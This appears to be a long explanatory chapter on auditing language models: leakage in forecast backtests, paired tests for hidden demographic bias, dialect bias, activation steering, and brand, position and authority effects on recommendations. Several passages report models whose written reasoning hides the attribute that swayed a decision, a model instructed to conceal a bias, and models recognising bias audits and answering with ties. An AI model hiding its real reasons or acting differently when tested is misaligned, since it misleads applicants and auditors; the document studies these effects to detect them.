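Paleka and colleagues show how outcomes can leak into a backtest even when the model has not memorised them. Sometimes a model can deduce the answer from the fact that the question has already been resolved. For example, if a researcher in 2025 already knows the answer to "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", it must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used data set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way with little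 or no forecasting.

Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. A page may have an early date but contain later updates. The ranking can also reflect later events. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently shows the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Excluding every page from after the cutoff date would not fix the ranking.

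A developer's stated cutoff date is also only a rough guide to what a model's training data contains. GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, normally answered that it had no information about any meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues concede that this may have been a guess based on October reports that a visit was being discussed. They regard the model's release date as the safe limit, provided that nobody later adds news to its standard instructions.

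Researchers can avoid much of this contamination in two ways. They can train models on text in chronological order and save a copy for each period, although people will not be using these copies for advice. Or they can ask models about events that have not happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) takes the second approach, asking models to estimate economic indicators before their official release. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) assumes that memory will contaminate many studies and aims to diagnose the contamination rather than remove it.

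Even on live questions, a model can find a prediction market's price in its search results and repeat it. Its forecast will then be as accurate as the market's but give the analyst no new information. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can make claims of matching human forecasters circular.

### An order of checks for one forecast

If the analyst has to decide today what to make of "70% likely", it makes sense to start with the checks that take little effort and could make the others unnecessary.

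1. Pin down the event. The question should say what counts as a cut and by what date. If the event may already have happened, or a page in the search results gives away the outcome, the answer is not a forecast.

2. Look for a copied number. If the prompt or the search results contain a market price or an economist's forecast of 70%, remove it and ask again. If the model's answer then changes a lot, the analyst may as well use the original source.

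3. Run the same prompt 20 times or so, in separate conversations. If the answers range from 55% to 80%, the difference between 60% and 70% means nothing, and the average is a better guide than any single reply. Agreement between runs proves only that the model is consistent, since it can repeat the same mistake.

4. Ask for the opposite. With 70% for a cut and 45% for no cut, the second answer implies a 55% chance of a cut, and the midpoint is 62.5%. Averaging cancels a tendency to overrate whatever the question names, but leaves any real optimism untouched.

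5. Remove the articles one at a time, with several runs for each version, and compare the changes with the variation found in step 3. Then check the articles that matter, because the model may have accepted a bad source without question. The written reasoning can suggest where to start, but an article it doesn't mention may still have moved the forecast.

6. Compare the result with an outside figure, such as how often the bank has cut rates in similar conditions, or a market price that the model has not seen. A large gap calls for a specific reason, and the analyst should be able to verify it.

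7. Look up the model's record on similar questions that it answered before the outcome was known, all of them from after its release. If events it put at 70% happened 55% of the time, she should lower the forecast accordingly. With only ten such cases the record is too short to justify much of a correction.

8. Check any advice separately from the probability. Suppose buying protection against a rate cut is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 65%. A model that says 60% and still recommends buying has made an error in the decision, whatever the true chance is. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and the costs, it reliably chose the right action if it could reason first, but in only 87% to 90% of cases if it could not. The analyst can do this last comparison herself.

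## Testing decisions about people for hidden bias

A bank can use a paired test to find out whether a model would have decided differently about the same person with another name, religion or postcode. The bank gives the model two inputs that differ in only one attribute and compares the decisions. It can do this even though it cannot check its refusals against outcomes the way an analyst checks forecasts.

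Many audits of language models copy the design of a study of employers published in 2004. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose the bank suspects that an applicant's religion affects the model's decisions. It takes 1,000 loan files and writes two versions of each, one in which the applicant volunteers at a church and one in which she volunteers at a mosque. It submits each version in a separate conversation, then groups the pairs by the two decisions they received.

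| | Mosque version approved | Mosque version declined |
|---|---|---|
| Church version approved | 480 | 40 |
| Church version declined | 20 | 460 |

The model approves 520 church versions and 500 mosque versions, a difference of 2 percentage points. The 940 pairs with matching decisions cancel out, so all the evidence is in the 60 pairs that flipped. If religion made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, and about 30 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts, $b$ and $c$, are from an even split:

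$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(|40 - 20| - 1)^2}{60} \approx 6.0.$$

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in about 1.4% of tests, or 1% without the small-count correction of subtracting 1. By the usual 5% standard, the model is biased with respect to religion.

The result is less convincing if religion was one of 20 attributes that the bank tested. Even if none of them had any effect, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The result for religion then no longer counts as significant. The effect could still be real. If the bank doubled the number of files and found the same proportions (80 flips one way and 40 the other), p would be about 0.0004.

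Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The 95% range for the 2-point difference is about 0.5 to 3.5 points when calculated from the pairs. Treating the two sets of files as unrelated groups of people would give a range of −2.4 to +6.4 points, which includes zero and so wouldn't establish a difference.

Because models sample their answers, some decisions flip even when the bank submits the same file twice. These flips go both ways equally often, so they don't create a false gap, but they make a real one harder to see. A test on borderline files will find a bias sooner, because an applicant with a hopeless credit record gets the same answer whatever her religion. But the gap measured on borderline files will be larger than the gap among all applicants.

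### What else changes with the attribute

A paired test shows that the change in the text caused the change in the decisions, but the attribute may not be the cause if the change also conveyed something else. American names that signal race often also signal class, so a model that marks down a name may be reacting to either. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) acknowledge in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that their large audit cannot separate the two, and that names also differ in how foreign they sound. Stating the attribute outright avoids this problem but makes the test easier for the model to detect.

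A useful control is a placebo pair, in which both names come from the same group. If swapping one typically white name for another flips as many decisions as swapping a typically white name for a typically Black one, the model is sensitive to names in general. Using many names per group also reduces the influence of any one unusual name.

Mistakes in the set-up can look like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for part of the test, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The Black names in that part happened to be on weaker applications. When the same applications were compared, the difference was 0.01 points. In rankings of four, being listed first also raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who always lists the white candidate first will therefore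 mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

### An automated search for attributes

The bank can only test the attributes it thinks of. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for attributes to test. They sort the inputs for a task into ten groups and give three from each to a language model, which lists attributes that might sway a biased human. They don't give it the decisions of the model under test. A second language model then writes two versions of each input, one with more of the attribute and one with less, and a third rejects attributes whose versions differ in other ways. For loans, 152 of the 256 suggested attributes remained after this check and the removal of duplicates.

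The model under test writes out its reasoning about each version before deciding. The program begins with about 200 inputs per attribute, applies McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction, and keeps adding inputs until it gets a clear result or further testing looks unlikely to produce one. Stopping early reduces the number of requests by about a third.

A significant result counts as an unverbalized, or hidden, bias if the reasoning cites the attribute as a factor in no more than 30% of the pairs that flipped. Most attributes came up either rarely or most of the time, so the exact cut-off made little difference.

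The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing software engineers to interview, approving loans and admitting students to a university. These are some of the biases they found.

| Model and task | Favoured version | Gap in acceptance rate | Cited when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal language | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
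| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

To test the effect of religion, the program varied a sentence about religious affiliation in 2,500 loan applications. In one pair of applications, changing that sentence reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but neither response listed religion among the reasons. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable concern in one response, but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who read only one of the responses would have found nothing wrong with it.

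In another pair of applications from the ethnicity result, a janitor in Ohio reports an annual income of $156,564 and asks for a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When it described him as African American, the model wrote that the income was strong and approved the loan. The suspicion was reasonable, but the model showed bias by applying it only to the Caucasian applicant.

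There were 52 significant results in total, with an average gap of 3.4 points. Many overlap because the program tested gender in several ways, for example by changing pronouns in one test and first names in another. For the models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, which had only three significant results, all 22 results on gender favoured women and all 21 on race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities.

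In the paper, a third of the 52 gaps have 95% ranges that include zero, but the evidence for these gaps is stronger than that suggests. The researchers calculated the ranges with a formula for two unrelated groups, which makes them too wide for paired data. Arcuschin and colleagues also say that the gaps should be read as lower bounds, because their strict tests discard borderline results. Strict tests lower the number of biases found, but the gaps that pass are more likely to be ones that chance has enlarged, so the reported sizes may be too high.

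The list also leaves out biases that the models disclose in their reasoning, which can be much larger. English proficiency moved one model's acceptance rate in hiring by 21.5 points, but it was left out because the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. This is partly why Grok 4.1 Fast had few hidden biases. Of 30 attributes that counted as hidden biases in the other models, 10 dropped out for Grok because its reasoning cited them and 17 because they had no significant effect on its decisions. For one attribute related to race, 67.5% of Grok's ordinary responses mentioned the subject, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok tended to note ethnicity and call it irrelevant. The method counts this as disclosure, so it would not flag a model that calls race irrelevant but is influenced by it anyway.

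To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to conceal it. The program found 34 of 40 such biases, always in the right direction. When they instructed the model to state its bias openly, the program correctly excluded all 40 cases. In five runs on loan decisions with Gemma 3 12B, the program found a gender bias every time but a bias for ethnic minorities only twice, so a single search that finds no bias is weak evidence that none exists.

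The Spanish result shows how hard it is to tell which attribute a test has isolated, because fluent Spanish could help an applicant as a skill or as a sign of ethnicity. The researchers therefore tried other languages on four models, using 200 résumés each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. Mandarin clearly helped with only one model. This suggests that ethnicity played a part, but the samples are small and the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

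### Hiring audits that disagree

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented candidates for 6,006 real job advertisements. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview, without writing out any reasoning. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white or male candidates, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female candidates.

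| Model and release | Only white candidate accepted | Only Black candidate accepted | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
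| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race, four for each advertisement. Those four pairs are not independent, since an unusual advertisement can affect all of them, so Gao and colleagues also calculated their uncertainty ranges by resampling whole advertisements. This did not change the conclusions. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white candidates, and seven favoured Black candidates even after a correction for testing 14 models. However, the comparison between generations includes only one older model, from 2023.

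Differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average gaps. GPT-oss-120b treated the races almost equally on average, but its decisions differed within 2,803 pairs, or 12%. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, so many of these differences probably depended on the particular names rather than on chance. A rejected candidate has a reason to complain if the other candidate in the pair got the interview, even if as many candidates of her own race benefited.

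Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a significant difference after correction. The models rated applications with Black names slightly higher, by 0.047 points, but this difference did not meet the corrected threshold for significance.

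The two audits may be consistent with each other. Both include Qwen3.5-397B, for which Gao and colleagues found a one-point gap. That gap would add 0.2 points to an average over five models, an amount within Vohra and Ravikiran's uncertainty range.

When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications that were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them as tied every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. In both cases, when asked what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The ties therefore don't show whether the models have a racial preference. To get usable results, Vohra and Ravikiran had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality. In hiring, that version ruled out a penalty for Black applicants larger than about a twentieth of a place in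 the ranking, but the tests of lending and emergency care were less precise.

Some audits find a disadvantage for a narrower group, such as Black men rather than all Black people. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a large experiment by An and others in which models gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to Black men's names. An auditor who averaged the scores of Black men and Black women could miss the disadvantage for Black men. Results for caste in India are mixed. One study found that models shortlisted more people with names from dominant castes, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

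An audit of real applicants can compare how often a model selects people from different racial groups. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had models score about 10,000 real applications after removing names and other personal details. They divided the selection rate of the racial group selected least often by that of the group selected most often. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.774, because it selected 59.3% of Native American applicants and 76.6% of Asian applicants. Its ratio between Black and white applicants was 0.96.

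Such a ratio can reflect differences in experience, proxies left in the résumé, or both, whereas a paired test varies only the attribute. The ratio is still informative, because a model can treat both members of every pair the same and still select far fewer people from one group if it relies on a criterion that few of them meet. Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, report a ratio of 0.957 for their own product. They also found it more accurate at predicting which candidates had advanced. If recruiters could see the product's scores when they chose those candidates, that comparison would favour the product.

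### Judging people by their dialect

Models that do well on tests using names could still treat people unequally because of how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. They gave models a sentence in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and the same sentence in standard American English. They then asked the models to predict what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

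The 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the dialect with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that Americans reported in a series of surveys that began in 1933. When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. This difference was largest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. Further tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that the models were not simply judging all nonstandard writing harshly.

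African American English also affected the models' decisions. They were less likely to match its speakers with jobs such as professor or economist and more likely to match them with jobs such as cook or guard. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

Those models are obsolete, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using both names and dialect. All 19 judged people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 percentage points. When the same self-introduction was written in African American English, all 19 judged the writer less hireable, by an average of 30 points. An employer who tested only names would have concluded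 that the models favoured Black applicants.

The exact size of the dialect effect is uncertain because it comes from only 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg put many features of the dialect into them, so the effect might be smaller for an applicant who uses only one or two. Some employers would argue that a formal style is a fair requirement for certain jobs. That argument is much weaker for a loan, but in tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B approved casually worded loan applications less often.

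Models can also be biased against dialects spoken outside the United States. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models attached more negative housing-related adjectives to Nigerian Pidgin and African American English than to the same content in standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, sometimes received more favorable adjectives, so the models were not responding to nationality alone. The way an auditor presents the texts may also affect the results. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports larger differences when models saw both dialects together, but it measured stereotypes rather than decisions.

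### Medical recommendations by patient group

In medicine it can be unclear which group a bias favours. The largest study, by Omar and colleagues (2025), used 1,000 emergency cases. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers presented each case in 32 versions that changed who the patient was but not the clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models.

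The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for patients with low or middle incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences.

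Extra medical care can harm a patient. An unneeded invasive procedure carries risk, and a psychiatric referral for someone with chest pain could delay the right treatment. The direction of a bias is easy to interpret in loan decisions, because nearly every applicant wants approval, but in medicine someone first has to establish what the right recommendation was. Single written cases are also simpler than a consultation, and Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* says the team planned to simulate longer clinical conversations next.

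The direction of bias can vary even within one model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on several clinical tasks. One, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and estimated that women needed less pain medication.

### Why the favoured group differs between studies

Part of the disagreement comes from what the auditors changed. A name, an explicit statement of race and a dialect can all indicate that an applicant is Black, but the models respond to them differently. The results also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes a widespread tendency to score women higher. It also cites work in which ChatGPT's assessments of candidates followed the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields. Arcuschin and colleagues tested hiring for only one job, in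 software engineering, so their results cannot show whether the models would also favour women who apply to be nurses.

Letting a model reason can change the size of a gap. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of 6 to 12 points. Using the same résumés, Arcuschin and colleagues later found gaps of 3 to 5 points when the models reasoned in writing first.

None of this explains why models favour women and Black applicants in so many recent tests that vary the applicant's name, when tests of human employers have found that they favour white applicants over Black ones. A common explanation is that post-training overcorrects. Developers know that journalists and regulators will submit résumés that differ only in the name, and they may train their models so strongly against the expected bias that the models show the opposite bias.

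Several findings fit this explanation. In the data from Gao and colleagues, models that favour Black candidates also tend to favour women, as one would expect if the same kind of training caused both. Törnberg found that every model favoured Black names on hireability, but almost all rated people with those names lower on other qualities, such as self-discipline and warmth. Post-training may therefore have corrected the judgement that auditors check most often and left many others uncorrected. Developers may have had less reason to correct for dialect because it is harder to spot than a name.

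But none of these studies compared a model before and after post-training while keeping everything else constant, and Arcuschin and colleagues call overcorrection a hypothesis for which they have no direct evidence. The newer models also had newer pretraining data. GPT-3.5 favoured white candidates even though OpenAI had already trained it on human feedback, so if post-training explains the difference between older and newer models, it would have to be because developers changed it, not because they introduced it.

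A direct comparison is difficult because purely pretrained models make decisions poorly. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B on mortgage applications, with A for approval and B for denial. The model approved every application, whatever the credit score, probably because "A" is the more common token in ordinary text. A paired test on that model would find no bias, since no decision could change.

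### Equal decisions from unequal activations

Tripathy and Buckmann, two researchers at the Bank of England, then examined what happens inside a model that passes the test. They gave the post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with a typically Black name on one application in each pair and a typically white name on the other. The model made the same decision in all but 22 pairs. It approved only the white applicant in 12 of those and only the Black applicant in 10, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.83). The gap in approval rates is therefore unlikely to be larger than about 0.7 percentage points in either direction. However, the applications covered a wide range of credit scores, and many were probably too weak or too strong for a name to change the decision.

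For each layer $\ell$, the researchers also subtracted the activations for the white version from those for the Black version and averaged over the $N$ pairs:

$$\mu_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_{\ell,i}^{\text{Black}} - h_{\ell,i}^{\text{white}}\right).$$

The length of this difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then dropped to about 8 in the last layer. In the layers checked, it was only around 1% of the size of the activations as a whole.

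Some difference is unavoidable, because the model has to represent the name. To see whether this difference could affect a decision, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of the average difference, $\mu_\ell$, to its activations. For 32 applications with white names that the model had approved, adding $40\mu_\ell$ in some of the middle layers turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Steering the model the other way on applications with Black names had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions on applications with Black names were easier to flip. The direction of the hidden bias therefore depends on the model, and the equal approval rates did not reveal it.

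Adding 40 times a difference of about 1% changes the activations by roughly 40% of their size, far more than a name would. An effect produced by such a large change is weak evidence about ordinary decisions, and the paired test suggests that names hardly influence those decisions.

To test whether any change of names would have the same effect, the researchers calculated the average difference between names of the same race. Steering with it flipped far fewer decisions, but that difference was also much shorter, so the same multiple of it changed the model's activations less. Length also complicates their finding that the difference from a late layer, inserted in a middle layer, flipped all the approvals at only 10 times its length, because the late-layer difference is longer to begin with. In both cases, adding random vectors of equal length would be a better control.

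Tripathy and Buckmann also searched four layers with sparse autoencoders and found no feature that represented race. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders' dictionaries of about 16,000 features may have been too small.

The hidden difference could also affect the bank's decisions without steering. The researchers found that rewritten instructions that never mentioned race, or a little further training, could make Gemma approve far fewer applicants with Black names. A bank whose model has passed a paired test should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt, retrains the model or switches to a new version.

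## Testing recommendations of products and sources

When a shopper asks a model for the best face moisturiser, there is often no correct answer to check the recommendation against. A model may rank CeraVe, a widely sold skincare brand, first because it makes a good moisturiser, or only because its name is common in the training text. We can't tell which from the list, since good products also tend to sell well and attract a lot of writing.

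### Swapping names and changing the order

An auditor can separate the possible causes by treating the appeal of each option, $U_j$, as a sum of parts:

$$U_j = s_j + n_j + r_j, \qquad P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}.$$

Here $P_j$ is the probability that the model picks option $j$, $s_j$ is the contribution of the option's stated specifications, such as price and rating, $n_j$ is the contribution of its name, and $r_j$ is the contribution of its position in the list. In a name-swap test, the auditor swaps the names and changes nothing else, so only the $n_j$ terms change. In an order test, the auditor shuffles the list, so only the $r_j$ terms change.

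Suppose two moisturisers have the same specifications, and the model picks the known brand 90% of the time. If that falls to 50% when the other product's rating rises by a tenth of a star, the brand name affects the choice as much as a tenth of a star does. But unlike an applicant's name, a brand name can be legitimate evidence. An established company has a record that buyers can look up, so preferring it is reasonable when the specifications don't favour either product. Someone still has to judge how much of the measured effect is justified.

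Position is easier to judge because it should never affect the choice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models shop on a mock web page that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then fitted an equation much like the one above. Their coefficients imply that with eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 4% of the time. If position had no effect, each would be chosen 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the second column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and an update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

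With only two options, the auditor can ask twice, reversing the order the second time. A model that picks the same option both times is choosing by content, and one that picks whichever comes first is choosing by order. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed thousands of such choices by older models and found that order determined the choice on 40% of the items in the median run and 84% in the worst. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of either position, but it also hides real preferences, because a model that always takes the first option will pick each option exactly 50% of the time, whatever the options contain. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites similar order effects in choices between investments.

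### Known brands against invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) ran a name-swap test on skincare. Each list had one well-known brand and nine invented ones, such as "HydraSync Therapy", all with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one product. The models chose the known brand in all 670 valid trials. They also chose the known brand every time in a smaller test with USB cables and batteries.

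This shows only that the name outweighs the random variation between runs. To test whether it also outweighs a real difference in quality, Chu and Hou offered the models two products, one of them from an invented brand, and gradually improved that one. When the specifications were identical, the models chose the invented brand about 5% of the time. They chose it 64% of the time when its rating was a tenth of a star higher, and about 97% of the time when its specifications were clearly better overall.

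The models behind the 64% figure differed widely. When the invented brand was rated a tenth of a star higher, GPT-4o-mini chose it in 92% of trials and Gemini in 83%, but Claude in only 22%. Even with the largest rating advantage tested, Claude chose it in only about 42%. Insensitivity to small rating differences could explain some of Claude's reluctance. Allouah and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model failed to choose the best-rated of several otherwise identical products 29% of the time when it led by a tenth of a star. But a model with only that weakness would still choose the better-rated product most of the time, so the brand name probably accounts for most of the gap.

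Chu and Hou also calculate that brand explains 1.2% of the variation in rankings, compared with 82% for specifications. These shares depend on how widely they varied the specifications. When the products were of medium quality, the known brand ranked 1.5 out of 10 on average, and the invented brands 5.6.

A test with one real brand and nine invented ones can't distinguish a preference for famous names from an aversion to unknown ones. Chu and Hou argue against aversion as the explanation because such a small advantage overcomes it, and because the cable brand Anker was harder to displace than the battery brand Duracell. The first argument rules out only a strong aversion. Separating the two explanations requires comparing a famous real brand with an obscure one.

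### Popular brands in generative search

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) made that comparison in *The Popular Get More Popular*. They gave four models 24 Italian shopping questions, each with five real product pages to rank, and replaced all the names on one page. Invented names lowered that page's average rank by 0.44 places, from 3.21 to 3.65. In versions that all used the same invented product name, a lesser-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented brand, and a better-known real brand did not rank significantly higher than the lesser-known one. The ranking therefore depended on whether the models could recognise the brand, but not on how famous it was. This fits an aversion to unknown names at least as well as a preference for famous ones.

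Monaco and colleagues also audited the answers that models give when users don't supply any pages. They put 80 questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, with and without web search, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for it on Google. With web search on, the models mentioned the most popular fifth of brands, and cited their websites, 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

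Web search did not weaken the link between a brand's popularity and how often it appeared in answers. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred when the models relied on memory, and in 0.89 more when they could search the web. The comparison is weak for Gemini, which searched in only 44% of the calls that allowed it. The link between popularity and citations was less consistent, and was significant in eight of the 12 combinations of engine and sector.

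Memory can influence an answer even when the model searches. In travel, GPT named 45% of the most popular brands it later mentioned in its first search query, before it had seen any results. For the least popular brands, the figure was 7%. About 14% of the brands that Gemini mentioned after searching appeared in none of the sources it had retrieved. The sources listed under a recommendation may therefore show where the model looked for support rather than where the recommendation came from.

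The audit can't establish that popular brands got more attention than they deserved, because nobody knows which brands the engines should have recommended. It also excludes brands that no engine mentioned at least five times, so it can't show how many good products were missing from the answers.

One paper describes a fragile advantage and the other a persistent one, but they mostly measure different situations.

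| What the model receives | Advantage of a known or popular brand |
|---|---|
| Ten products, identical except for the name | Chosen in 100% of trials |
| Two products, the unknown one rated a tenth of a star higher | Chosen in 8% to 78% of trials, depending on the model |
| Five different product pages, with the names on one replaced | 0.44 places out of five |
| A question without a list of products | Mentioned 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand |

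The name affects a recommendation less when the model has other information to distinguish the products. A shopper who pastes in a list with prices and ratings can therefore worry less about the name's influence, at least with some models. If she asks an open question, the model first has to recall or find candidates, and it may leave out a better product.

The papers differ on retrieval. In a small trial by Chu and Hou, a program gave the model only the five product descriptions most similar to the shopper's request. When no competitor used special marketing, the known brand was never among the five, so the model never recommended it. The program ignored how well known a brand was, whereas GPT searched for popular brands by name. Chu and Hou call their result preliminary, and the audit is better evidence about the services people use.

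### Claims of authority and popularity

Sellers can also influence recommendations through product descriptions. Monaco and colleagues rewrote their pages to be clearer, more fluent or more authoritative without changing any facts, and the pages rose only about 0.02 places. Chu and Hou added made-up facts. When an invented brand claimed that dermatologists had co-developed its product and that a clinical trial had succeeded, the models chose it over the known brand 73% of the time, although the specifications were identical. The claim was worth as much as an extra 0.17 stars in the product's rating. Warnings about limited stock had little effect, and a more boastful version of the medical claim reduced how often Claude chose the invented brand from 55% to 9%.

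The medical claim gives a brand less advantage when competitors also make it. In lists of ten, one invented brand with the claim reduced the known brand's share of recommendations from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands made the claim, the known brand's share recovered to 94%. Chu and Hou warn that a brand without the claim becomes invisible once others make it, because the models never recommended an invented brand without the claim in 1,414 such trials. But the models had not recommended these brands when no brand made the claim either, so their share did not fall.

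Testing when such cues lead to a worse choice requires lists with a known best option. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such lists for three tasks. In shopping, the best product met all the buyer's requirements and each rival missed one. In recruitment, the best candidate met three criteria and each rival met two. For scientific papers, the best option had clearly higher scores from human reviewers. They then added a cue to one of the weaker options, such as an affiliation with a famous laboratory, a recommendation from a chief executive or a claim of high sales. The table gives the resulting fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

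| Model | Authority, papers | Popularity, papers | Authority, shopping | Popularity, shopping | Authority, recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.5 | 25.5 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 24.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 18.5 | 5.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the four models, lost the most accuracy to authority cues on papers and in recruitment, so newer models are not necessarily more resistant. But small differences in the table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in recruitment before the researchers added any cue varied from 56.5% to 91% between tests where it should have been the same.

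The benchmark also treats the cues as worthless, although in ordinary life a chief executive's recommendation or strong sales would be some evidence of quality. A model can reasonably give them weight, but it cannot check them, and a seller can make them up for free. Like brand names, the cues mattered most when the candidates were closely matched. When the rival candidates met only one of the three criteria, GPT-4o chose correctly about 99% of the time with or without the claim of authority.

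### Text written by language models

A description can also gain an advantage from who wrote it. Laurito and colleagues tested this in *AI-AI Bias* (2024) by offering models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a language model. According to Żatuchin's re-analysis of the final data, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges did so 36% of the time. In the original experiment, however, people preferred GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers, choosing them 167 times and the human ones 88 times.

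Żatuchin found no sign that each model recognises and favours its own writing. The five models chose their own product descriptions 78.8% of the time and those by the other models 77.5% of the time. Over all three kinds of text, the difference was 1.9 percentage points and could be due to chance. The study could detect only differences of about four points or more, so a smaller one may exist. The models seem to share a preference, perhaps for predictable text. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text that was easier for them to predict, whoever had written it.

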